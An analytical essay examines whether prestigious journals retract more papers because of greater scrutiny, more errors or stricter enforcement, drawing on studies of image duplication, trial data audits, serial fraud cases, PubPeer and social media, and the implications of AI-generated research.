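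Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang, who devised the retraction index, later took part in an inspection that found the opposite pattern. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) examined 20,621 papers from 40 journals. All the papers mentioned the Western blot, a laboratory method that shows proteins as dark bands in a photograph. Elisabeth Bik searched every paper for images that appeared twice but supposedly showed different experiments. Casadevall and Fang reviewed whatever she flagged, and a paper counted as containing a duplication only if all three agreed.

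They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 29% of these, an image appeared twice unchanged, which could be an honest mistake. In 46%, the second copy was shifted, rotated or reversed. In the remaining 25%, somebody had altered an image, for example by copying a band from one part of it to another.

Among papers from 2005 to 2014, duplications were less common in journals with higher impact factors (p = 0.019). With 40 journals, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of about −0.37, so impact factor accounts for roughly 14% of the variation between journals. In their 2012 study of retractions for fraud and error, Fang and colleagues found that retractions were more common in journals with higher impact factors, a link of similar strength.

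If both results are right, differences in detection and enforcement must be larger than the retraction counts suggest. Suppose image fraud is half as common in a prestigious journal as in an ordinary one, but the prestigious journal's retraction rate for it is three times as high. Then the share of papers with image fraud that are detected and retracted must be six times as high at the prestigious journal.

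The inspection was not perfectly even. Bik viewed the papers on the publishers' websites, so she knew which journal each came from. She did not routinely check supplementary figures, where leading journals often put many of their images. The sample also left out papers that journals had already retracted or had corrected for image problems. Retractions are too rare to affect the result much, but if leading journals had corrected more of their bad images, their papers would look cleaner than they originally were. A paper's country of origin may also matter. In PLoS ONE, papers from China and India were nearly twice as likely to contain duplications as their share of the sample would predict, while papers from the United States were 40% less likely.

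Bik and colleagues suggest that leading journals may catch bad images before publication, or that authors may prepare images more carefully for those journals. The Journal of Cell Biology, which inspects the images in manuscripts before publishing them, had the lowest rate of papers with bad images, at 0.3%. The International Journal of Oncology had the highest, at 12.4%. People who fake images for a top journal may also do it more skilfully, in ways a visual check would miss.

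The study also found duplications in fewer than 2% of papers from 1995 to 2002, 3.6% of those from 2003, and around 4% or more in most later years. Bik and colleagues conclude that bad images became more common, so the rise in retractions cannot be due only to better detection, the explanation Fanelli had given. They acknowledge that the low resolution of older images may have hidden some manipulation.

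Later inspections of narrower samples have found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40% of the articles it covers on subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. It also cites rates of 19% in preclinical research on depression, 16% in the journal Toxicology Reports and over 25% in a sample from Bioengineered. The inspectors used different methods, so these rates cannot be reliably ranked, but they suggest that the field or journal can matter much more than impact factor.

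The link with impact factor may also have changed since 2014 as more publishers have begun to screen images. The American Society for Microbiology's journals, for example, now use software for this, according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*.

### Protein structures

Brembs thinks the strongest evidence that prestigious journals publish worse work comes from structural biology. *Quality of protein crystal structures* (Brown and Ramaswamy, 2007) compared structures in the Protein Data Bank, adjusting for resolution (the finest detail visible in the X-ray data), protein size, novelty and date, and found a larger share of poor structures in general-science journals. Brembs presents data from Ramaswamy in which the average quality of structures in Cell, Molecular Cell, Nature, the EMBO Journal and Science is significantly below the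 overall average.

Two years after the original study, Read and Kleywegt (2009) published a reply, *Case-controlled structure validation*, which Brembs's survey does not discuss. They paired each structure from the same five journals with a structure of similar resolution, size and date from another journal. They had expected the five journals to do worse, and chose the comparison partly to check that their method could detect a known difference.

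| Measure | Other journals | Five high-impact journals | Matched structures from other journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution in ångströms (lower is finer) | 2.12 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Mismatch with data held back as a check (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| Local mismatch with the data (lower is better) | 0.138 | 0.169 | 0.151 |
| Protein backbone angles in the favoured range | 95.5% | 93.1% | 93.8% |

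Matching removed about 70% of the gap in two of the quality measures and about 40% of the gap in local mismatch. Read and Kleywegt concluded that there was little evidence of a systematic difference. They attributed the earlier result to Brown and Ramaswamy's assumption that quality changes linearly with resolution. The relationship is strongly curved, so a straight line predicts better scores for low-resolution structures than scientists usually achieve. Leading journals publish more low-resolution structures, so this error would make their papers look worse than they are.

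Yet the remaining gaps all favour the less prestigious journals, and more than half of the gap in local mismatch remains. Matching on resolution may also remove part of the effect of haste. A team that fears being beaten might accept blurry data rather than spend months growing a better crystal, and matching would then compare its paper only with others that used equally blurry data. Hill and Stein avoided this problem by counting resolution as part of quality, although important proteins may simply be harder to crystallise.

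The evidence from structural biology therefore gives the error explanation some support, though less than Brembs suggests. Read and Kleywegt also note that high-impact journals published a disproportionate number of the prominent structures later shown to be seriously flawed, but other scientists may have examined those structures most closely.

### Small samples and exaggerated effects

Clearer support comes from psychiatric genetics. Munafò and colleagues took 81 studies that linked particular genes to psychiatric traits and divided each study's result by the pooled result of all studies on the same question. Brembs and colleagues report that the studies in journals with higher impact factors exaggerated the link more and had smaller samples.

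Small samples can exaggerate effects without any misconduct. Suppose a treatment truly raises a score by 0.1 standard deviations. In a study of 100 people, the average change has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so every significant positive result is at least about twice the true effect. With 400 people, a change of 0.1 is enough. A journal that prefers striking results from small studies will therefore tend to publish exaggerated ones.

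Small samples also reduce a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. In *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, Szucs and Ioannidis (2017) extracted 26,841 statistical tests from 3,801 psychology and neuroscience papers in 18 journals. Median power to detect a medium-sized effect was 46%, according to the paper's 2021 correction. If one in ten tested hypotheses is true, lowering power from 80% to 46% raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36% to 49%.

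Median power was lower in journals with higher impact factors, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.46 depending on effect size. Szucs and Ioannidis attribute this to a difference between fields. Cognitive neuroscience journals, whose studies often use expensive brain scans, had the smallest samples and the highest impact factors. This would produce a negative correlation across the 18 journals even if prestige made no difference within either field.

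Results from single fields conflict. Brembs and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between impact factor and statistical power in 650 neuroscience studies. Dougherty and Horne (2022) report in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* that another study found a correlation of about −0.42 in social psychology.

Scientists who test a treatment on animals should assign them to groups at random, and whoever measures the outcome should not know which animals received the treatment. Macleod and colleagues checked whether 2,671 papers on animal models of eight diseases described these precautions. Brembs reports that papers in higher-ranked journals mentioned randomisation less often, while mentions of blinded assessment did not vary with rank. Some researchers may have randomised their animals without saying so, particularly where a journal limits the length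 of the methods section.

### Misreported statistics and gene names

Clerical errors are easier to count because software can find them. Dougherty and Horne used data from statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers an author reports. The data covered 667,208 tests from 45,144 papers in psychology and neuroscience. In 12.6% of the papers, at least one result was reported on the wrong side of the 5% significance threshold. Authors had reported 8,515 non-significant results as significant but only 1,589 significant results as non-significant, so many of these errors are probably not random slips.

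Dougherty and Horne found that the error rate fell from about four per 100 tests in journals with the lowest impact factors to just under two in those with the highest. Nearly all of the improvement came between impact factors of 0 and 2. But Brembs reports that Szucs and Ioannidis found the opposite in 18 journals, where such errors were more common at higher impact factors. These are probably the same 18 journals as in their study of statistical power, which all had impact factors above 2. If so, their sample left out the range where Dougherty and Horne saw nearly all of the improvement.

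Something similar may explain the conflicting results in medicine. Brembs and colleagues describe two studies of surgery journals in which higher-ranked journals published stronger kinds of evidence, but the impact factors ran only from 0.5 to 2.0 in one and from 0.7 to 1.2 in the other. A study of anaesthesia journals with impact factors up to 3.5 found no significant link, and a study that included some very prestigious journals found that compliance with statistical guidelines varied widely regardless of rank. Quality may improve between the bottom and the middle of the rankings and then level off. A comparison of Nature with ordinary specialist journals would not show that improvement.

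Dougherty and Horne also estimated how strongly each significant result supported its hypothesis. Across the range of impact factors, the estimated probability that the hypothesis was true fell from about 90% to 87%, a difference too small to matter much in practice. In 190 attempts to replicate psychology findings, those from higher-impact journals were replicated somewhat less often, but the evidence for a real difference was inconclusive.

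They found little sign that highly cited papers contain more errors. Papers with at least one significance error averaged 52 citations and the rest averaged 47, but the link disappeared after they adjusted for field, year and other factors. Nieminen, Carpenter and colleagues (2006), in *The relationship between quality of research and citation frequency*, likewise found no association between the quality of statistics in medical papers and how often the papers were cited.

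Microsoft Excel can turn a gene name such as SEPT2 into a date. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann et al., 2016) screened the supplementary files of papers in 18 journals and found corrupted names in 704 of the 3,597 papers with gene lists (19.6%). Errors were more common in journals with higher impact factors (Spearman correlation 0.52). More than 20% of the papers with gene lists in Nature and Nature Genetics had corrupted names.

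Ziemann and colleagues suggest that leading journals may simply publish more and larger datasets. If Excel corrupts one gene name in 1,000, a list of 50 genes has a 5% chance of containing an error, and a list of 500 has a 39% chance. Error rates also vary by species. In a later, larger sample, *Gene name errors* (2021) reports corrupted names in 31% of papers with human gene lists and 39% of those with mouse lists, but only 9% of those with chicken lists. A journal that publishes mostly human and mouse genetics could therefore have a high error rate even if its authors and editors are as careful as any others. The correlation still suggests that prestigious journals are not especially good at catching a well-known mistake.

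### Scans by language models

Language models can search for many kinds of mistake at once. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that costs less than $0.50 per paper. It lists objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and reviews the list to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from three leading machine-learning venues (the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR).

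The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and the checker caught 60% of them. If both rates apply to the whole sample, the true average is about 4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough, partly because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and partly because the 60 papers were not typical. The checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each.

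Most of the mistakes were minor, but in one paper, a false step in the probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The table shows how often the checker flagged a mistake as potentially substantive, meaning that it could change a result or mislead readers.

| Venue | Years covered | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake | Flagged mistakes per paper, 2025 only |
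|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 2018–2025 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| NeurIPS | 2021–2025 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 5.9 |
| TMLR | 2022–2025 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.5 |

TMLR had a higher overall rate of flagged mistakes than the two conferences, although it puts less weight on novelty. This is only weak evidence against the error explanation, because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018 and the checker flagged fewer mistakes in older papers. In 2025, NeurIPS had the most flagged mistakes per paper. All three venues are well known, so the results do not show how they compare with obscure ones. Bianchi and colleagues did not break the results down by citations or compare papers chosen for talks with those shown only as posters. Both comparisons would test the error explanation more directly, and the checker is cheap enough to make them practical.

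Error scans are of little use unless people check a sample of the results. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three other models whether articles in eight journals from the publisher MDPI contained "clear errors". One model said yes for almost every article, and another said yes for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal.

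Models also miss some kinds of defect more than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. Together the systems caught 93, and the other seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A model may therefore overlook a missing description of how researchers assigned animals to groups, even if it would notice a wrong one.

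A scan applied to every paper can also catch errors more often in some fields than in others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which three language models caught 47% of planted citation errors in machine-learning papers but only 17% in astrophysics papers. The machine-learning errors were easier to catch on average, but the models would still have caught about 40% of them if the mix of errors had been the same as in astrophysics. The models may know the machine-learning literature better. A system that looked up and read the cited papers had a much smaller gap, catching 53% in machine learning and 47% in astrophysics.

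Even when applied equally to all papers, checks that rely on what a model learned in training could find more errors in prominent work, whether or not it contains more of them. People write more about famous results, so models probably learn more about them and may be better at spotting mistakes in papers on those topics. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found that one paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. The checker had no search tool, so it must have got the right figure from its training.

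Checking whether cited works exist requires less background knowledge. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found at least 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers, so less established authors seem to do worse, at least on this defect. The invented references also disproportionately credited prominent scholars, which could raise those scholars' citation counts without more people reading their work.

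### Which defects could lead to a retraction

The error explanation is about defects serious enough to retract a paper for, and most of these checks look for something milder.

| Defect | Field | Pattern in more prestigious journals | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated images | Biomedicine | Fewer | Correction, or retraction if serious |
| Poor protein structures | Structural biology | More, but a smaller gap after matching | A better structure |
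| Exaggerated gene links | Psychiatric genetics | More | Larger studies |
| Low power | Psychology and neuroscience | More overall, none in one large neuroscience sample | Larger studies |
| No mention of randomisation | Animal research | More | Better reporting |
| Errors about significance | Psychology and neuroscience | Conflicting results | Correction |
| Corrupted gene names | Genomics | More, perhaps because of larger datasets | Correction |

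Studies in psychiatric genetics support the error explanation most clearly, followed by those in structural biology and animal research. Studies in psychology and neuroscience don't consistently support it, and the image study counts against it. The error explanation can account for retractions only if prestigious journals also publish more fraud and serious blunders, which none of the favourable studies tested.

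The image study comes closest to measuring the kind of misconduct that leads to retractions. Bik and colleagues found altered images in 196 papers, about 1% of their sample, whereas journals have retracted about 6 in 10,000 papers in PubMed. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that most papers with altered images have not been retracted.

Image checks cannot detect invented numbers, such as the clinical trial data that the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii fabricated. If prestigious journals attract more fraud of that kind, image checks would not reveal it.

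## What happens when the same papers are examined more closely

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal Anaesthesia, has searched for invented numbers that an image check would miss. He assessed 526 randomised controlled trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For most, he had only the manuscript, which gives averages for each group of patients. For 153, he also had the individual patient data, a spreadsheet of every measurement for each patient.

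### Trials with and without patient data

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) but in only 6 of the 373 without them (2%). With a spreadsheet he could sort the rows, colour repeated values and look for copied runs of numbers. His category of false data also includes impossible values and wrong calculations, some of which were probably honest mistakes. He called trials "zombies" if they were so badly flawed that he thought a journal would have retracted them had the flaws emerged after publication. These made up 26% of the trials with spreadsheets and 1% of the others.

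Both gaps may exaggerate the effect of closer examination, because Carlisle did not choose the trials at random and those with spreadsheets may have been worse to begin with. Until early 2019 he requested data only when something had made him suspicious, such as incredible results or an author's earlier false data. After that, the journal requested data for every trial from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

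It is fairer to compare all the trials that arrived before this change of policy with all those that arrived after it.

| | Before March 2019 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials submitted | 314 | 212 |
| Spreadsheet seen | 16 (5%) | 137 (65%) |
| False data found | 12 (4%) | 61 (29%) |
| "Zombie" trials found | 8 (3%) | 35 (17%) |

A sudden sevenfold rise in false data is hard to believe, even if submissions became somewhat worse over these three years. The choice of countries cannot explain the rise either, because it also appears among Chinese trials alone. Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 of these trials before the change, when he saw eight spreadsheets, and in 23 of 49 after it, when he saw 48 spreadsheets.

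The choice of countries matters more for the most serious defects. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) reports that the journal also requested data for any trial it had provisionally accepted. After the policy changed, Carlisle saw 29 spreadsheets from outside the seven countries. His figures show false data in 12 of these (41%), but he classed only one trial as a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 from the seven countries (31%). His own judgement may explain some of this difference, because he knew where each trial came from and writes that he might have classed some of the zombies as viable if other authors had submitted them.

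Carlisle did not always spot the problem at once, even with a spreadsheet. He had spent hours editing one provisionally accepted trial, and was on its fourth revision, before he noticed repeated sequences of numbers. The authors then explained that a medical student had made the data up. Another trial was already in print when he obtained its spreadsheet, which took him more than 24 hours to analyse.

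Bramley and his co-authors re-examined 209 trials from the period after the change, including 35 with defects serious enough to warrant retraction. All 35 had patient data available. They came from single hospitals or centres and tended to have fewer authors, but otherwise looked much like the rest. On a standard checklist for bias, 34% of them were rated high-risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems. Bramley and his colleagues found little in the manuscripts that would have let a careful reader pick out the bad trials. Their argument is partly circular, since an editor without the data would rarely have had enough evidence to put a trial in the worst category.

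This supports the attention explanation only in part. Closer examination finds many more bad trials, but extra readers of the same manuscript might find very few, because they would not see the spreadsheet. Authors went on to publish 15 of the zombie trials, all but one in other journals. Most of the manuscripts that Bramley and colleagues examined included no offer to share data, so readers of those journals would probably have seen only the summary figures.

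### Rereading one author's work

When investigators reread an author's other papers after a first exposure, as they did with Naoki Mori's, those papers get much closer scrutiny than they did before.

In February 2011 a German medical association reported that 88 articles by Joachim Boldt, in 18 journals, lacked ethics committee approval. The journals' editors then jointly announced that they would retract them, according to *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns*. Steen and colleagues attribute 69 retractions for fraud in 2011 to Boldt and his associates. These retractions came an average of 80 months after publication, and two-thirds of the papers had been in print for at least five years.

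Boldt was a leading authority on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors give to patients who have lost blood, and many scientists had read his papers and used his results. They could not have learned from the articles alone that no ethics committee had approved the work. New pooled analyses found that starch had no overall effect on survival, but when researchers left out seven studies by Boldt's group, they found that starch significantly increased deaths (*Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch*).

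A letter in *Anesthesia & Analgesia* challenged Yoshitaka Fujii's data in 2000, but the journal published 11 more of his articles afterwards. Its editor, Steven Shafer, later apologised for this "inadequate response", according to Retraction Watch's *Major fraud probe of Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii may challenge retraction record* (2012). In 2012, Carlisle reached much the same conclusion as the letter when he showed that chance was very unlikely to have produced Fujii's numbers. This time people acted, according to Nautilus' *How the biggest fabricator in science got caught*. Yentis's *Infamous names in anaesthesia* (2012) reports that 23 editors-in-chief worked together on the case. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists examined 212 of Fujii's papers and concluded that he had faked 172 of them between 1993 and 2011. It found clearly reliable data in only three.

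The delay after 2000 was therefore mostly a failure to act on a warning. Similarly, scientists wrote to journals with concerns about the work of Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese bone researcher, almost ten years before the first retractions.

In *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026) found that at least one of six people, including Boldt, Fujii and Sato, was an author on 290 (22%) of 1,330 retracted trials. These trials were retracted after a median of 5,111 days, or 14 years, compared with 482 days for the others. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because half of the other trials dated from 2020 or later and had at most about five years to be retracted before the data ended in November 2024. But Steen and colleagues also found a gap in older data, where retraction took an average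 of 52 months for authors with more than five retractions and 28 months for everyone else.

Steen and colleagues also counted 241 fraudulent papers that journals took at least five years to retract. Only 25 were by authors with no other retractions. After five years, people seem rarely to discover a fraud unless they catch its author over another paper.

A full review of an author's work can also find problems in papers that hardly anyone would have checked otherwise. *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* reports that investigators faulted 142 articles by the anaesthetist Hironobu Ueshima, many of them letters to journals. Journals also retract a much larger share of the papers faulted in these reviews than of suspected paper-mill products. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which journals had retracted all but 9% of the papers by such authors that deserved retraction.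 Journals had retracted 29% of the suspected paper-mill products that Richardson and colleagues identified.

Trials by less notorious authors get far less scrutiny. Lyu and colleagues also cite an assessment of 95 trials that medical reviewers had already included in evidence summaries. The assessors had serious concerns about six and some concerns about another 24. Journals had retracted or attached a warning to only two of those 30.

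These cases show that many bad papers can stand for years until somebody examines them properly. They cannot show how many bad papers a similar review of an ordinary scientist's work would find, because investigators chose these authors after discovering misconduct. Medical associations and universities can also demand records that readers never see.

### Time to retraction

If more readers make a flaw more likely to be found, they should also find it sooner. Steen and colleagues tested this on their sample of retracted papers, using a journal's impact factor as a rough measure of how closely people examine its papers. Retractions for fraud came slightly sooner in journals with higher impact factors, but the correlation was only −0.12, so impact factor explained about 1% of the variation in timing. The link was not significant for honest error or for all retractions together. The researchers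 concluded that scrutiny did not appear to be a major factor.

Like the average Furman and colleagues calculated, this test leaves out flawed papers that nobody caught, so it is much less sensitive than it looks. Suppose people expose flawed papers at a constant rate of 0.5% a year in ordinary journals and 5% a year in leading journals, and we count retractions for ten years after publication.

| | Ordinary journals | Leading journals |
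|---|---|---|
| Rate of exposure per year | 0.5% | 5% |
| Flawed papers exposed within ten years | 5% | 39% |
| Average time to exposure, for those exposed | 5.0 years | 4.6 years |

In this example, ten times as much scrutiny exposes eight times as many flawed papers, but the average exposure comes less than five months sooner. A difference that small would be hard to see because retraction times vary by years. The 1% figure is therefore consistent with scrutiny having either a large effect on detection or almost none.

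The time to retraction also includes the time a journal takes to act. Leading journals may act faster, even if readers notice fraud in them no earlier than at other journals.

### Comments on PubPeer

Comments on PubPeer are dated, so the time before a paper's first comment can be separated from the time the journal then takes to retract it. Journals have retracted 59,843 papers since the site opened in October 2012. Of these, 20,784 (about 35%) had PubPeer comments before they were retracted, and the median time from first comment to retraction was ten months, according to PubPeer's own figures in Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026).

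Dorothy Bishop's figure for highly cited papers was 58%. The attention explanation predicts a difference in this direction, since outside critics should play a larger part in exposing papers that many people read. But the comparison is rough, because Bishop covered only 2021 to 2025, while the overall figure goes back to years when few people used PubPeer. The overall figure also includes thousands of obscure papers from mass clean-ups, many of which the publishers' own staff found.

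In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, editors had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern without knowing that anyone had criticised the papers on PubPeer. The critics and editors may have spotted the same obvious flaws.

A comparison by the researcher Brookes gives stronger evidence that publicity matters. He followed papers whose data people had questioned, some on blogs and some only in private. Publishers took some corrective action on 23% of the first group and 3.1% of the second, as Else reported in *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’*. Somebody had already noticed a possible problem in every paper, so differences in detection cannot explain the sevenfold gap. Publishers may not have heard about the private discussions, or they may have acted on the public ones because other people were watching. The bloggers may also have chosen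 the clearest cases. Brookes warned that the sample was small and consisted mainly of images from the life sciences.

If publicity does put pressure on publishers, the attention and enforcement explanations overlap, because a prominent paper might attract more people who look for flaws and more people who notice when a journal ignores a complaint.

Retraction Watch also describes an attempt to learn what authors think of this scrutiny. Researchers contacted nearly 100,000 people whose papers had either drawn comments on PubPeer or cited a paper that had. Fewer than 1% replied, too few to show how authors in general respond to criticism.

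### News and social media

News coverage reaches far more people than PubPeer, but it can have prompted only a small share of retractions. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined 15,461 retracted papers from 2012 to 2021, excluding bulk retractions, in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* Only 4.5% had appeared in the news before retraction, and 29% had at least one mention on X (formerly Twitter).

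The researchers compared the most mentioned papers with unmentioned ones of a similar age, in the same field and with similar journal and author citations. Journals retracted papers with many news or X mentions significantly sooner. They also retracted papers with many blog mentions sooner, but that difference was not significant. Papers that are retracted later have more time to collect mentions, which should make the most mentioned papers appear to be retracted later, so the opposite result is stronger evidence than it first appears.

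However, the reasons for retraction differed between the two groups. Mistakes accounted for 61% of retractions among papers with heavy news coverage, compared with 32% among the unmentioned papers. Retractions for mistakes took an average of 783 days, while those for falsification and manipulation took 1,142. Based on the average time for each reason, the different mix of reasons alone would make retraction about 110 days faster for the papers in the news. Zheng and colleagues did not match papers on the reason for retraction, and they say they have not shown cause and effect.

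They also found that 89% of the papers with heavy news coverage had at least one negative mention beforehand. But they used software that scores the emotional tone of words, which might well count an article about a deadly disease as negative. People who read the posts themselves found much less criticism. *Can social media provide early warning of retraction?* (2025), by the same team, reports that 8.3% of 604 retracted papers had drawn a critical tweet before retraction, compared with 1.5% of 668 similar unretracted papers.

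That is a clear difference, but over 90% of the retracted papers had no critical tweet. A critical tweet is also weak evidence that a paper will be retracted. If journals retract one paper in 900 and these percentages hold generally, a paper with a critical tweet has about a 0.6% chance of retraction.

A retraction, or rumours that one is coming, can also draw attention to a paper. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that online attention peaks around the month of retraction and is greater for highly cited papers. A study that counts every mention before the retraction notice may therefore include reports of an investigation already under way.

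Peng and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only mentions made before the retraction and within six months of publication. The retracted papers still got more mentions than the matched papers, and on Twitter this held even when critical tweets were excluded. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) reports that the average share of critical tweets was more than twice as high for the retracted papers. So the extra attention usually came before the retraction, although bolder claims could still explain it.

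### A randomised test

The policy change at Anaesthesia is the best evidence that closer examination itself exposes more bad papers, because it sharply increased the number of trials Carlisle could check properly. But it involved one journal and one main inspector. It cannot show that papers in prestigious journals get more of this scrutiny, or that such a difference explains why those journals retract more.

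To test this, researchers could draw equal samples of published trials from leading and ordinary journals and randomly select half of each sample for close checks. Inspectors who did not know where a trial had appeared would request its patient data and examine every trial the same way. They would report each serious defect to the journal in a standard letter and wait, perhaps five years, to see how it responded. The unchecked trials would show how many retractions occur anyway.

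If leading journals had a higher retraction rate among the unchecked trials, the checked trials would help show why. The table gives the result to expect if one explanation accounted for the whole gap.

| Explanation | Serious defects that inspectors find | Share of reported defects that journals retract |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Equally common in both groups | Equal |
| Error | More common in leading journals | Equal |
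| Enforcement | Equally common in both groups | Higher in leading journals |

If attention were the cause, the retraction rates of the two groups should also move much closer together once inspectors had examined both equally.

The experiment would be feasible for trials, where serious defects may be common. If 10% of trials in one group had a serious defect and 5% in the other, inspectors would need to check about 430 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five hours per spreadsheet, checking all 860 would take about 4,300 hours. For a defect that affects 1% of papers in one group and 0.5% in the other, they would need to check about 4,700 from each.

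Getting the data could be harder than checking them. Paul Bramley's *Ask, and it shall be given you* (2025) examined 68 trials for which Anaesthesia had requested patient data before publication, whether or not anything looked suspicious. The journal received data for 59 (87%), but authors had a reason to cooperate because they wanted it to accept their work. Authors whose papers are already in print would have less to gain, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

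For six trials (9%), the request alone also led authors to report errors in their own manuscripts. In an experiment on published papers, some authors might likewise correct or withdraw their work before anyone inspected it. The researchers would therefore have to compare all the trials selected for a check, including those whose authors refused, with all those not selected.

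## What the pattern predicts for machine-generated research that few people read

AI systems can now produce research faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimated that one person would need about 160 working days to review what their AI agents had produced in a few weeks.

Scientific output as a whole is also growing quickly. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) report in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* that mathematics listings on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, were 33.5% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The number of authors with at least ten mathematics papers in those months rose from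 107 to 289. The timing fits the spread of capable AI tools, but the study does not estimate how much of the growth those tools caused.

Researchers developed the attention, error and enforcement explanations for papers written by people, so what they predict for machine-generated research is inference.

### A fixed number of readers

Suppose readers can study 5,000 papers a year closely, 2% of papers are seriously wrong, and readers notice the problem in half of the wrong papers they study. Suppose also that the papers they study are as likely to be wrong as any others, and that journals retract every paper found to be wrong. The table shows what happens if machines raise output from 10,000 papers a year to 100,000.

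| | 10,000 papers | 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that readers study | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Papers that are seriously wrong | 200 | 2,000 |
| Errors that readers find | 50 | 50 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Errors that nobody finds | 150 | 1,950 |

The larger literature contains ten times as many errors because error prevalence is still 2%. It looks cleaner because the detection rate has fallen from 25% to 2.5%, which cuts the share of papers with a detected error to a tenth. Nee and colleagues argue similarly that if a researcher can produce *k* times as many manuscripts and peer reviewers have no more time, each manuscript gets roughly 1/*k* as much checking.

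Dividing the errors found by the number of papers read closely would give 1% in both cases and reveal the problem. But nobody records how many papers have been read closely, so a retraction rate has to be based on the number published.

In the larger literature, the absence of a retraction is also weaker evidence that a paper is right. In the smaller literature, 1.5% of unretracted papers are wrong, compared with 2% of all papers. In the larger one, 1.95% of unretracted papers are wrong, so a reader learns almost nothing from the absence of a retraction. In either literature, a paper that somebody has studied closely without finding a fault has about a 1% chance of being wrong.

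The number of readers can grow, but some evidence suggests that it is not keeping up. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If invitations roughly doubled, reviewers accepted about as many as before.

In Achim's own model, reviewing could even decline. Editors cannot see a paper's quality directly, so they rely partly on its scope, because weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. AI makes it easier to imitate. Editors must then either demand still more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or stop distinguishing between strong and weak researchers. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge, and reviewers respond by volunteering less time. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops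 increasing verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if editors make the best possible decisions. This result depends on quality being hidden. If editors could see it, easier production would never reduce verified knowledge in the model.

### What each explanation predicts

If attention drives retractions, people will check famous machine-generated results thoroughly and won't check most of the others. A lack of retractions among the less famous results will not be evidence of whether they are sound. Retractions will be concentrated among the best-known results even if errors are equally common in the rest.

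Growth in research output may make attention even more uneven. Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers and found that new work has more trouble becoming established as a field's output increases, according to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, raises the possibility that people will go back to trusting names and track records where vetting the work is impractical. That might not lead to more checking of well-known sources, since readers in Lacetera and Zirulia's model trust stars and check them less.

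The error explanation gives a mixed prediction. An AI system does not need a permanent job, so it lacks one of the motives that may lead scientists to fabricate results or rush. But the people and companies that use it may still have such motives, and they choose which outputs to publicise.

That choice can favour mistakes even if everyone is honest. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of containing a hidden bug that makes the result look better than any genuine one. Someone who publishes their only attempt has a 1% chance of publishing a mistake, but someone who makes 100 attempts and publishes the most impressive has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though each attempt is just as reliable.

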